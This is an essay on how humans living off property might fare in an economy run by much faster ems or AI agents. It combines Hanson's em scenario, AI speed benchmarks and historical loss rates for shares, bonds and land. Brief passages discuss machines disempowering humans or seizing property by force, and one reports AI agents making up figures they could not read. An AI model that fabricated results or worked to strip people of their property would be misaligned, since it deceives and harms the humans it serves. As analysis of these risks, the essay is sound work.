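# Fast AI Economies and Slow Human Property Owners

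## The scenario and the argument

If machine minds come to do most of the world's work, people will earn little by working and will have to live off what they own, such as land, houses, shares, bonds, patents and pension rights. Machine minds may also think much faster than people do. A *slow owner* is a human who holds property in an economy where far faster agents make most of the decisions. Writers disagree about how slow owners would fare. Some expect them to retire comfortably on fast-growing investments. Others expect them to lose those investments within a few years, or even months, through more rounds of legal, political and financial change than any human could follow.

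### The Age of Em

An *emulation*, or *em*, is a computer model of a particular human brain. Engineers would scan the brain, record its cells and their connections, and build a model that processes signals in the same way. If the model is good enough, it thinks and acts as the original person would, and people could talk with it and persuade it to take a job. Futurists have discussed ems since at least the 1970s, mostly asking whether they are possible, conscious, or the same person as the original. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) tried to work out what sort of society ems would form by applying standard results from economics, physics and the social sciences.

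Because an em is software, an employer can turn one excellent programmer into ten thousand by copying it. Competition among the copies drives wages down to little more than the rent on the hardware that runs them, which is too little for humans to live on. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said that all humans must therefore quickly retire.

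Ems can also run at different speeds, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. The *speed ratio*, k, is the number of years of experience or thought a machine mind has in one human year. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson gives a plausible range from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, hardware permitting. He puts the typical em near k = 1,000, partly because an em can work for perhaps a hundred subjective years before its mind grows too inflexible to compete. At k = 1,000, those years fit into about five calendar weeks, so the em can finish its career before the economy changes enough to make its skills obsolete, whereas a slower em's job would change during its career.

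*Subjective time* is time as a mind experiences it. At k = 1,000, a calendar day holds about 2.7 subjective years, a month about 82, and a year 1,000. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, gives more than three years per day, which is slightly too high. While a human sleeps for eight hours, an em experiences about eleven months, and during a two-week holiday it experiences about 38 years.

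Hanson expects the em economy to double in size every month or so, perhaps faster, where the world economy now takes about 15 years. He bases this *doubling time* on two arguments. The first is that factories today can produce their own mass in machinery within weeks or months, and in an em economy they could produce workers as fast as any other equipment. The second is a historical pattern. By Hanson's figures, the population of foragers doubled about every 250,000 years, the population of farmers about every 1,000 years, and industrial production about every 15 years. Each change of era multiplied the growth rate by between 64 and 256, and a similar jump from today's rate would give a doubling time of between three weeks and three months. Earlier eras also lasted only seven to ten doublings each, and ten monthly doublings take less than a year, so Hanson expects the em era to last a year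 or two of calendar time before something else replaces it. He calls these results "clearly fantastic predictions" that rest on "only a few data points".

An economy that doubles monthly is about 4,000 times larger after a year. This would look like an explosion to a human but sluggish to a typical em, who would experience 82 subjective years between doublings, or growth of less than one per cent a year. Hanson concludes that the em world would seem more stable to its inhabitants than ours does to us. This matters for property because it leaves open how much upheaval a subjective year would contain.

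At the start, humans own everything from which the em economy grows. In a published abstract from the book, Hanson hopes they could keep a good part of it as real estate, stocks, bonds and patents, and so become the retirees of the new era. They would live on their investment returns, far from the hot, crowded em cities. Their share of the world's wealth would fall, but the total they own would rise quickly. For example, if the economy grows 4,000-fold and the human share shrinks to a hundredth of what it was, humans become forty times as rich.

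Hanson observes that today's workers rarely kill retirees or steal from them, partly because of family and social ties and partly because robbing them would endanger the legal and financial order that workers also rely on. He hopes the same restraint would extend to humans, but does not treat this as certain. A collapse or big revolution in em civilisation could kill humans, along with the retired ems who run at slow speeds to save money. He advises people to hold assets or insurance before the transition begins, since it might take only five years.

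By its own account, the book says little about humans. The economist Bryan Caplan complained at Econlib (2016) that it has vanishingly little about the lives of biological people, whom he and almost everyone else would regard as their real descendants. Reason's review is gloomier than Hanson about what happens to humans. In its forecast, which involves no seizure by force, human investors do well at first, but wilier ems then outcompete them and resources flow towards companies and institutions under em control.

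The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a related scenario in his book *Superintelligence*. He calls it multipolar, meaning that no single agent takes over the world. *Superintelligence 17*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, lists the conditions: cheap substitutes for human labour arrive quickly, regulation is light, and property rights are strongly protected. Capital then earns all the income. Humans who own capital become very wealthy, and those who own none depend on charity or redistribution. Bostrom also considers a much poorer outcome, in which most humans might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". The group's host doubted this in the next instalment, *Superintelligence 18*, and argued that biological humans would do quite well if they hold some capital, do not multiply too much, and do not let others steal or manoeuvre away too much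 of their property. The host thought these risks were not very large. The argument about slow owners is meant to show that the risk to their property is very large.

Hanson assumed that ems would arrive while ordinary AI software was still less than halfway to human ability. Software has turned out to be the quicker route, so the fast agents of a future economy now look more likely to be *AI agents*, programs that are trained rather than scanned from brains and that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman discusses explosive growth in such an economy and how humans and machines might coexist with neither side dominating. Much of the problem for a slow owner is the same with ems or AI agents, because it comes from the difference in speed. However, AI agents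 need not have the human memories and attachments that ems start with.

### What an owner has

A *property claim* is a right to an asset or its income that depends on others continuing to recognise and enforce it. A share in a company, for example, is worth something only as long as a registrar keeps the owner's name on the list, the directors pay the dividend, a court will order them to pay if they refuse, and somebody will carry out the court's order. A coat, by contrast, keeps its wearer warm whatever anyone else thinks. Land is closer to the share, because a farmer standing in a field cannot for long keep out a neighbour whose deed the courts prefer. Nearly all the wealth of a retired human in an em economy would consist of claims, since the assets that earn the money would be computing centres, factories and firms that the owner never sees.

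Registrars, judges, legislators and managers renew this kind of recognition every time they act on it, and they can stop doing so. Hanson's comparison with retirees rests on this idea. Retirees keep their savings because the people around them continue to have reasons to leave those savings alone.

Some owners lose title to their property through *expropriation* (the taking of property without full compensation, by law or by force), bankruptcy, fraud or a missed deadline. Others keep their title while it loses its value. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives the example of the old landowning class. Industrialists began with much less, but industry earned higher returns than land and could expand far more easily, so they soon surpassed the landowners in effective wealth without taking their land. Owners of new forms of capital, such as AI systems or computing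 power, might likewise surpass people whose wealth is in today's assets. The argument below calls a claim "emptied" when it loses its value in this way. A fall in the human share of a growing economy does not count by itself because, as already explained, the owners could still be getting richer.

### The argument in five premises

The case against the comfortable retirement runs as follows.

1. Agents far faster than humans make most of the decisions.
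2. Law, politics and finance change at the pace of those agents.
3. Property claims face a real chance of loss per unit of such change.
4. Slow owners cannot notice and respond in time.
5. Neither shared law nor delegates make up for this.

So human claims are likely to disappear, or to become empty, within a short human time, even if nobody sets out to rob humans.

"Shared law" in the last premise means a single body of law that protects both fast agents and humans, so that an attack on human property rights would weaken everyone's. A *delegate* is a fast agent that acts for a slow owner, such as an AI trustee or an em of the owner's brain.

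A hypothetical shareholder owns part of a computing firm whose managers are ems at k = 1,000. While the shareholder sleeps, the firm merges with a rival, moves to another jurisdiction and asks holders of the old shares to register for new ones. The managers allow a subjective year for this, which they consider generous, but it expires in under nine hours. If the law of the new jurisdiction then allows six subjective years to sue, the shareholder has a little over two days to find a lawyer and file. Nobody has broken a law or wished the shareholder harm, and a delegate awake through the night would have dealt with the matter easily. This is why the argument needs its fifth premise.

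The argument from speed differs from the more familiar one that AI systems would seize everything by force. A violent seizure requires machines that want what humans have (or want humans out of the way), that can act together, and that can defeat the governments and armies opposing them. The argument from speed requires only that institutions keep changing, as they always have, at a rate that the fast agents find normal, so it could hold even in a world of law-abiding ems. A reader may therefore accept it while thinking a machine coup very unlikely, or may fear a coup but reject the argument from speed, for instance because they think machines could protect slow owners by acting as their delegates, if the machines were loyal.

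How quickly claims are lost depends on numbers that the premises leave open. Let the *loss rate*, h, be the chance per year that a claim others still honour is lost. If h is constant, the *survival rate*, meaning the share of claims still honoured after t years, is exp(−h × t). Premises 2 and 3 together mean that the years in this formula are the fast agents' years, so the survival rate after t human years is exp(−h × k × t). Suppose, purely for illustration, that the loss rate is one in a thousand per year. On the human calendar, 95 per cent of claims survive for fifty years. On the calendar of agents with k = 1,000, half are lost in a little over eight human months, 37 per cent remain after one human year, and effectively none remain after fifty.

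By the same formula, a slow owner would need a loss rate of about one in 72,000 per subjective year to have an even chance of keeping a claim through fifty human years at k = 1,000. Hanson's em era ends after one or two years, but a period of around fifty years is relevant because a person who retires in middle age needs the claim to last through whatever era comes next as well. So premise 3 has to mean that the chance of loss is large enough, once multiplied by the speed ratio, to matter within a human life, not just that it is above zero.

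Most of the premises are empirical. Whether agents a thousand times faster than people would make most decisions depends on hardware and on which jobs reward speed. Whether law, politics and finance would keep pace with them depends on institutions. Hanson's later essay *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* suggests that they would, since it expects digital minds to have much faster rates of change "of all sorts", but a human legislature that kept its calendar and its veto would still change at human speed. The history of property provides evidence about the chance of loss per unit of change, though all of it comes from societies in which owners and officials lived at the same speed. Whether owners could respond in time depends on procedure as well as human attention, since a rule that made everybody wait for human replies would give slow owners time to respond.

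Premise 5 is mainly about incentives. Shared law protects humans only if the fast agents who run it gain more from keeping humans inside it than from letting them drop out, and the agents would have to keep concluding this through thousands of subjective years of revision. A delegate protects its owner only if it has reason to serve someone who can check its work perhaps once in a subjective decade. Incentives also matter to premise 2, because fast agents who found human-paced procedures a burden would have a motive to avoid them.

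## How much faster machine minds could run

The survival formula multiplies the loss rate h by the speed ratio k, so a tenfold error in k distorts the forecast as much as a tenfold error in h. The last column of the table below uses the previous section's illustrative loss rate of one in a thousand per subjective year, and assumes that losses accumulate in the fast agents' subjective time.

| k | A human day feels like | A 30-day notice feels like | A subjective year passes in | A 25-year generation passes in | Half of all claims are gone after |
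|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 10 months | 5 weeks | 2.5 years | 69 years |
| 100 | 3.3 months | 8.2 years | 3.7 days | 3 months | 6.9 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 82 years | 8.8 hours | 9 days | 8.3 months |
| 10,000 | 27 years | 820 years | 53 minutes | 22 hours | 25 days |

At a speed ratio of k = 10, a slow owner who retires at sixty and lives to ninety has about a 74 per cent chance of keeping a given claim for life. At k = 100, the chance is 5 per cent. The argument therefore does not depend on Hanson's typical speed of k = 1,000, but it is weak if the ratio stays near 10.

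### Serial speed and parallel copies

*Serial speed*, measured by k, is how fast a single mind thinks. *Parallel scale* is how many minds work at once. Raising either one increases the amount of work finished per human hour (*output per human hour*), which is what most people notice when they call AI fast. A thousand ems at human speed and one em at k = 1,000 both do a thousand hours of work in one human hour. But the single em ages about six weeks in that time, while each of the thousand ages only an hour.

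Bostrom makes a similar distinction. *Speed superintelligence*, by Pablo, defines a *speed superintelligence* as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together, and it does best on work that can be divided up. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group as the instalments mentioned earlier, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one.

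METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has to make this distinction when it decides how long a task is. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them. Debugging a complex system is a long task, because each fix exposes problems that make sense only to somebody who knows what has already failed.

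Legal and political change is mostly like debugging, because each step depends on the result of the last. A legislature passes a tax, taxpayers find a way around it, and the legislature amends the tax in response. Adding legislators does not shorten this sequence much. Extra people also do little to speed up the turnover of generations, in which people who made a promise are replaced by people who only inherited it. After one human year, a million copies running at human speed are each one year older and can still remember what they promised human owners a year earlier.

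So copies running at human speed could satisfy premise 1, that agents other than humans make most of the decisions, if "far faster" means only that they get more work done. But premise 2, that law, politics and finance change at the agents' pace, requires serial speed if it means that generations of change pass within months.

Running many minds in parallel could still hurt a slow owner. A million clerks could revise ten thousand regulations in the same week, and someone whose property falls under many of them would have many revisions to read. But large groups of minds have to spend time communicating with each other. *Superintelligence 5* observes that companies and governments move slowly compared with the people in them. A shop can react to a thief at once, but only because its managers worked out the procedure months or years earlier.

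A further complication is that developers replace AI agents so often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By November it had been deprecated in favour of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. The agents who deal with an owner's property might thus change several times a year, whatever the value of k. Unlike a new generation of people, however, a new model has not lived through decades of events that could make an old promise seem outdated.

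### What speed costs

Hanson's rule is that the cost of an em (a brain emulation) rises in proportion to its speed. He bases this on the brain being a very parallel machine built from slow parts, which lets an engineer speed up the emulation by giving it more or faster hardware. In the *Scales* section of his book, he estimates the "top cheap" speed, the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional.

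Human nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, which is one million to 300 million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about ten billion times faster. If a program could work out whether a neuron should fire in 10,000 of these switching cycles, an emulated brain (em) would run about a million times faster than a human one. Hanson adds that energy and cooling could lower the top cheap speed. The figure of 10,000 cycles is only an example, since nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

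If cost is proportional to speed, an hour of thought costs the same at any speed. A firm that needs a thousand hours of drafting can rent hardware for a thousand ems at human speed or one em at k = 1,000 for the same price. The choice then depends on the job. In Hanson's account, fast ems can coordinate more tasks, while slow ems can do fewer tasks but do them better, so managers and programmers run fast. A very fast em might spend its whole subjective life building one software system.

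At very slow speeds, the cost of running an em is no longer proportional to its speed, because of memory. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that an em at half speed needs half the computing but just as much memory to hold the contents of its brain. Once memory makes up most of the cost, slowing down further saves very little. Hanson's middle estimate for the speed of the slowest ems, based on figures that Grace's group collected, is a ten-billionth of human speed.

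A mind's speed also affects what size of body it can control naturally. Small limbs swing back and forth more quickly than large ones, so a faster mind needs a smaller body. For a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, Hanson arrives at a body about a millimetre tall. In a human-sized body, a half-second arm movement would feel to that mind like eight minutes. In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he says that ems who manage tiny, fast machinery must be fast, while those who run supertankers can be slow. Most ems would run near the speed of whoever they deal with.

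Bostrom considers higher speeds still. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes the passage from *Superintelligence* in which an emulation at k = 10,000 reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At k = 1,000,000 it does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. Bostrom also imagines a mind at k = 10,000 watching a friend drop a teacup, which takes "several hours" to reach the carpet. (A fall of one metre would in fact take about 75 subjective minutes.)

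People who warn about the dangers of AI sometimes illustrate this speed gap with slow-motion film of commuters on a railway platform. Even slowed only twenty-six-fold, the commuters hardly seem to move. The viewer then has to imagine machines that run ten million times faster than people, to which humans would seem more like plants or rocks than beings with opinions. The comparison fairly shows how hard it would be for slow human owners to make themselves heard.

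The figure of ten million is much less reliable. It comes from comparing the speed of a transistor with that of a neuron, but a mind needs a great many transistor operations for each thought. The chips behind GPT-6 Astra switch more than a billion times per second, but the model produces fewer than fifty *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per second.

Today's language models also do not follow Hanson's rule about cost. They write one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's parameters from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculated what happens when an operator spreads this reading over N chips. In a simplified form of his result,

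time per token = a × (√N − 1) + m / N

Here m is the time a single chip needs to read the whole model. The constant a depends on how many layers the model has, how often the chips must combine their results in each layer, and how long a signal takes to pass between them. Adding chips shrinks the reading time towards zero but lengthens the time they spend communicating, so beyond a certain N, more chips make the model slower.

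In this version of the calculation, running a language model at its fastest possible speed costs only about three times as much per token as running it at its cheapest. Going any faster requires better hardware or a different design, however much the owner spends. Erdil found that the quickest commercial services for two Llama 3 models, running on ordinary Nvidia chips, were already within a factor of two of the limit. If Hanson is right, an em could instead buy speed almost indefinitely at a steady price.

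### What does not speed up

The speed of light limits how far apart two fast minds can be and still talk naturally, because the signal between them must take less time than their reactions do. For ems running at 1,000 times human speed (k = 1,000), Hanson puts the maximum distance at 15 kilometres. Light crosses that in 50 microseconds, which an em experiences as a twentieth of a second. At k = 10,000, the maximum distance would be about 1.5 kilometres.

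Signal delay restricts conversation more than it restricts government. A message from London to Sydney and back takes at least 0.11 seconds, which is about two subjective minutes at k = 1,000. Colonial governors changed a good deal of law while waiting months for letters from London. A worldwide legislature would begin to resemble one that works by post only at around k = 1,000,000, where the exchange would take more than a subjective day.

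Construction, transport and experiments on living things are harder to speed up. At k = 1,000, a six-month building project lasts 500 subjective years, and a van's one-hour trip across town lasts six weeks. Moving the van ten times faster would take a hundred times the kinetic energy. Hanson expects ems to respond by making things locally and building quickly from modular units. He also thinks running ems faster would do little to raise economic growth, which depends more on how fast factories can copy themselves. So even if ownership law changed quickly, the mines and buildings people own would change slowly.

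Energy limits how many fast minds there can be. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so equally efficient hardware would need 20 kilowatts at k = 1,000. A billion such ems would use about as much energy as the whole world does now. Hanson expects special reversible hardware to need much less energy than a brain does at the same speed, but he still expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of an em city. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which relates the value of current AI's work to the energy it takes, counts the processors and memory but not the building's overhead.

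Finally, fast agents may have to wait for slow ones. Suppose a merger takes a hundred days among humans, including one day for a vote by human shareholders. Agents at k = 1,000 could do the other ninety-nine days of work in under two and a half hours, making the whole merger about 91 times faster. Even at k = 1,000,000, the vote would still take a day, so the merger could never be more than a hundred times faster. If the vote took ten of the hundred days, the limit would be ten times. By this rule, known as Amdahl's law, an institution's k can be far below the k of the minds in it as long as some step needs a human.

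Hanson expects ems to match the speed of their partners, so the officials who deal with humans might be slow themselves. A shareholder could then phone the registry and reach a clerk who speaks at a normal pace. But Hanson also told io9 that the cultures of ems at different speeds would quickly get out of sync, so the clerk might know little more than the shareholder about what the faster ems had decided that morning.

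### How fast AI models work now

The speed of current AI models is the nearest thing to a test of these ideas. Nobody knows whether a language model experiences anything, so its speed ratio has to mean how quickly it gets through a text or task compared with a person given the same one.

Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 45 to 49 tokens per second. At the usual three quarters of a word per token, that is about 2,100 words per minute. *Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) instead counts each token as a whole word, so it equates ten tokens per second with 600 words per minute. People speak at roughly 150 words per minute and type at roughly 40, so k is about 14 for speech and about 50 for typing. Speech is probably the better comparison, because much of what such a model writes is its own reasoning. Models read faster than they write, since they can process the words of a prompt in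 parallel. GPT-6 Astra accepts about 1,500 pages at once, which would take a person about fifty hours to read.

Specialized chips can produce text much faster. AI := Driven's *AI Model Comparison* (2026) lists 965 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark and 17,000 for Llama 3.1 8B on chips designed by Taalas. Those speeds are about 290 and 5,100 times as fast as human speech. Text generation alone has therefore already passed k = 1,000, though Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model that could not be trusted to manage a pension fund.

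The time a model takes to finish a task depends on how much it writes and how fast. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* calculates time per task by dividing the number of tokens a model uses by its output speed. On the firm's standard set of tasks, the fastest model takes 0.6 minutes on average. GPT-6 Astra takes 3.1 minutes at its lowest effort setting, where it scores 43, and 19.2 minutes at its highest, where it scores 57. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 while using 27,000 tokens per task, compared with 78,000 for Claude Fable 5.1. At equal output speeds, Claude Fable 5.1 would therefore take nearly three times as long.

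Direct comparisons with people give lower ratios than the text speeds do. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) recorded people and AI agents doing the same computer tasks, such as analysing data and designing a web page. On the tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time, so k was about 8.5. They also took 96.4 per cent fewer actions, so most of the gain came from taking fewer actions rather than from doing each one faster. Part of the difference in actions comes from how they were counted, since an agent might enter a whole file in one action where a person enters a phrase. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than people's, and some agents made up figures that they could not read from a scanned bill.

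METR likewise describes agents as typically several times faster than humans on the software tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and have to look up less. It does not publish exact times because they vary too much with the provider and the set-up. On its better-known measure, the *time horizon*, four hours means that an agent has an even chance of replacing four hours of serial human labour, however long the agent takes (METR, 2026), so the measure does not show how fast agents work.

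Even a leading model is slow at operating ordinary software through a screen. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on the OSWorld 2.0 test, down from about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The highest ratio for whole professional tasks comes from *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of work from 44 occupations. Human experts needed 404 minutes on average for a task, and GPT-5 was 90 times faster, which means that it took between four and five minutes. But experts judged its work better than the human version only 39 per cent of the time, and they needed 109 minutes to review it. If the expert reviews each attempt and redoes the failures, the expected time is

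model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

With GPT-5's figures, this comes to about 360 minutes, so the ratio drops from 90 to 1.12. Letting the model try repeatedly raises the ratio to 1.39. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes the same objection to the common claim that models are a hundred times faster than professionals, because the claim leaves out the time needed to specify the work, check it and fit it in with other work.

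Models have improved a lot since GPT-5, but better models alone cannot raise this ratio much. With a 109-minute review, even an instant and flawless model would finish the job less than four times faster than the expert. The four OpenAI models in the speed comparison also did not get faster as they got better. Counting only the model's time, GPT-4o, the weakest, was 327 times faster than the experts, and GPT-5, the strongest, was 90 times faster.

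The ratio depends mostly on whether anyone checks the work. A firm that trusted GPT-5 enough to skip the review would have raised the ratio from 1.39 to 90 with the same model. The ratio compares how long a single task takes, so a chain of such tasks, each waiting for the last, would speed up by the same factor.

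## How long property claims have lasted

History is the only evidence for h, the loss rate in the survival formula exp(−h × t). At a loss rate of 0.5 per cent a year, 61 per cent of claims last a century, half last 139 years, and under 1 per cent last a millennium. The owner has a 99.5 per cent chance of keeping the claim through any given year, so no particular year would alarm them.

A historian can estimate h by dividing the number of losses by the total years at risk across all claims. If ten families each hold a farm for fifty years and the state then confiscates one of the farms, that is one loss in 500 farm-years, or 0.2 per cent a year.

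How long property claims have lasted depends on whether a claim that has lost most of its value counts as lost. In a yearbook published by Credit Suisse (2015), the economists Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton traced investments in 23 countries from 1900. Someone who held short-term French government bills and reinvested the interest kept legal title throughout, but by the end of 2014 had 4 per cent of the original real value (what the money would buy after inflation). A family's position relative to other families is a separate matter, because it can survive the loss of every asset if the children become bankers or marry well.

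### Survivorship bias

For a long time, most estimates of share returns came from the United States, which has excellent records and has never had a revolution that wiped out its shareholders. Relying on such a country can lead to *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. The New York exchange dates from 1792, when the Dutch and British stock markets were already nearly 200 and 100 years old. American shares now make up about 62 per cent of the value of the world's stock markets, according to *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026). In 1900 the total was spread fairly evenly between countries, and an investor could not be sure which would do best.

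Failed investments also tend to drop out of the data. Morningstar (2020) gives the example of some old Chinese railway bonds. They are presumably a total loss, but they are missing from the best-known estimate of world bond returns, probably because revolutions destroyed the records.

A century without a loss in one country would be weak evidence about the loss rate even if nobody had picked the country for its success. The chance of such a century is 90 per cent if the annual loss rate, h, is 0.1 per cent, 37 per cent if h is 1 per cent, and still 5 per cent if h is 3 per cent. A century without a loss is therefore compatible with any annual rate from zero to about 3 per cent, and at 3 per cent half of all claims disappear within 23 years. A better estimate needs data from many countries, including those whose markets disappeared.

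### Shares

Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices from 39 national markets going back to the 1920s. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3 per cent a year after inflation, the most of any country. The median for the other countries was 0.8 per cent. Both figures exclude dividends. Over 75 years, the American rate multiplies an investment by more than 23, while the median rate less than doubles it.

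NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary of an earlier version of the study, shows that including failed markets lowers the measured growth rate. A world index that counts each market only since its last interruption grew by 5.35 per cent a year from 1921 to 1995. When Jorion and Goetzmann included the failed markets and assumed that each had lost half its value, growth fell to 4.74 per cent a year. Over 75 years, that difference leaves an investor with about a third less.

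Half is a generous assumption for the worst cases. After the revolution of 1917, the Soviet government expropriated private assets and repudiated the state's debts. The Chinese communists did the same in 1949. Credit Suisse's yearbook treats both as total losses for domestic investors, although a few Chinese assets held outside the mainland may have kept some value. Investment Officer, a trade publication, counts a second Russian wipeout in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Those losses fell mainly on foreigners, since Russians could trade on the Moscow exchange again within a month.

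These cases give a rough loss rate of 0.11 per cent a year, based on three total losses in about 2,770 market-years. That is close to the one in a thousand used for illustration earlier. Dimson and colleagues have continuous histories for 21 countries from 1900 to the end of 2025, which provide 2,646 of those market-years. Russia and China add about 130 from the periods when they had markets. With so few losses, chance alone could explain the observed rate if the true rate were anywhere between 0.02 and 0.3 per cent a year.

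The database probably leaves out more failures than successes. Communist governments also ended the share markets of Warsaw, Prague, Budapest and Havana. Suppose ten such markets are missing, and each ran for fifty years before its investors lost everything. Adding them would give 13 losses in about 3,270 market-years, or 0.4 per cent a year, and these ten markets would affect that rate more than the records of all 21 countries that survived.

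A share index also overstates how well an individual owner would have done, because its compilers keep replacing failing companies with new ones. About 80 per cent of the value of American shares in 1900 was in industries that are now small or extinct. Somebody who bought shares in a few companies that year and never traded them would have held a very different investment from the index.

However, investors can do well even in a declining industry. Railways shrank from 63 per cent of the American stock market to less than 1 per cent, but Dimson and colleagues found that railway shares still beat the market. British canal shares did much worse, losing over 70 per cent of their price in the quarter century after the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825, although nobody took the canals from their owners.

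Keeping title to an asset can be worth a great deal even after the asset has lost most of its value. German shares lost 88 per cent of their real value in the Second World War and its immediate aftermath. Between 1949 and 1959 they rose by 4,373 per cent, which more than made up for the fall, but only for people who still owned them. Russians who owned shares in 1917 had no such recovery, and when Moscow had a stock market again in the 1990s, it listed new companies with new owners.

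### Government debt

The records of government debt go back further. *Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) covers 327 restructurings of debts that governments owed to foreign private lenders, in 205 spells of default since 1815. In a restructuring, the lenders accept less than the government promised them. The share they give up, called a *haircut*, ranged from nothing to 100 per cent and averaged about 45 per cent. The size of haircuts has barely changed in two centuries, so modern courts and international institutions do not seem to have made defaults any milder.

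How often governments default is harder to work out, because countries began borrowing at different times. *Sovereign Bonds Since Waterloo* (Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2022) follows the prices of foreign-currency bonds from up to 91 countries between 1815 and 2016. If all 91 had owed money throughout, 205 spells of default would mean about one every ninety years per country, or 1.1 per cent a year. Most of them borrowed for only part of that time, so the true rate was probably higher. The rate also varied widely between countries. NBER's *Explaining Why Investors Hold Sovereign Bonds with Default Risk* counts four defaults by Russia since 1815, seven by Greece, eight by China, nine by Venezuela and ten by Mexico.

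A default rarely ends the claim. Meyer and colleagues found that governments seldom repudiate a debt completely and that the median loss is below 50 per cent. Lenders also charged enough interest to cover their losses. Across the two centuries, foreign government bonds earned more than 6 per cent a year after inflation, even counting the losses from defaults and wars. A lender who spread money over many governments and reinvested the interest grew richer, even though one borrower after another defaulted.

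A good average return is therefore poor evidence that claims survive. If 0.5 per cent of claims are lost entirely each year, the average return falls by only half a percentage point, and the few owners who lose everything bear the whole loss. According to the NBER summary of the share study, the $24 paid for Manhattan would have grown to about $1.6 billion by 1995 at 5 per cent interest. At a loss rate of 0.5 per cent a year, a fund set up at the sale in 1626 would have had about one chance in six of surviving to pay it out.

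For people who lend to their own government, inflation is often a greater danger than default, since the government can repay them in money it prints. German prices rose by 209 billion per cent in the hyperinflation of 1922–23, and bondholders lost everything. Bonds bought afterwards lost 91 per cent of their real value in the Second World War and its aftermath. With the Russian and Chinese repudiations, that makes four near-total losses for domestic bondholders. Over about the same number of market-years as before, this is a rate of at least 0.14 per cent a year. The count excludes the slow decline of French bills because that loss has no single date.

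### Land

Landowners cannot move their land abroad or hide it from people who want to redistribute wealth. The Bolsheviks' 1917 Decree on Land abolished private land ownership in Russia without compensation. In Japan after 1945, under American occupation, the government bought out landlords at fixed prices, and inflation soon made the payments almost worthless. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from nearly half to about a tenth.

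guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay on why machines might respect human ownership, collects several further cases. In the 1830s, the American government stripped the Cherokees and other tribes of their lands and sent them to Oklahoma, although it had signed treaties with them. In Tasmania, British colonists killed much of the native population in a short war and removed the survivors to a penal colony, so the original inhabitants lost the whole island.

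The essay also discusses War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of nationalising industry, requisitioning crops and eliminating private trade between 1918 and 1921. Production collapsed, and Lenin retreated within a few years. According to guive, this shows that a complex economy needs secure property, which may well be right. But Lenin's retreat did not give the old landowners their estates back. A society can return to private property after a few years and still leave the previous owners poor, so a retired human would need their own claims to last through the interruption.

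Conquerors do not always take all the property of the people they conquer. The Mongols and the conquistadors did not, and neither did the British Raj in India. Some Indian royal houses from before colonial rule kept their lands through a century or more of British rule and until 1948, after the British had left.

India's princes kept their claims through conquest but later lost them in an orderly vote. When they gave up their states after independence, the new government promised them annual payments called *privy purses* and wrote the promise into the constitution, the strongest legal guarantee available. Parliament abolished the payments by constitutional amendment in 1971, about twenty years later.

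Other princely families had lost their states much earlier, in the 1840s and 1850s, when the East India Company annexed several whose rulers had died without a natural heir. Without a full list of estates, historians cannot tell whether the survivors were typical or lucky, so they cannot calculate a loss rate from the Indian case. The case does show that a far stronger power may leave existing owners in place for generations.

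### Family wealth

Family wealth has the longest record. In 1427 Florence surveyed the property of every household to tax it. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, compared that survey, which covers about 10,000 families, with the city's tax records for 2011. They matched about 800 surnames, shared by 52,000 present-day taxpayers.

Barone and Mocetti could not trace each taxpayer's actual ancestors, so they used surnames instead. They estimated how rich the people with each surname were in 1427, then tested whether people with the richer surnames are still richer today. They found an *elasticity* of 0.02 to 0.03, which means that if people with one surname were 10 per cent richer than people with another in 1427, those with the same surname today are 0.2 to 0.3 per cent richer. A family from the 90th percentile of wealth in 1427 has descendants about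 12 per cent richer than those of a family from the 10th percentile. For earnings, the difference is 5 per cent. To check that this was not a coincidence, they shuffled the modern surnames at random a million times. Fewer than 1 per cent of the shuffles gave a link as strong as the real one.

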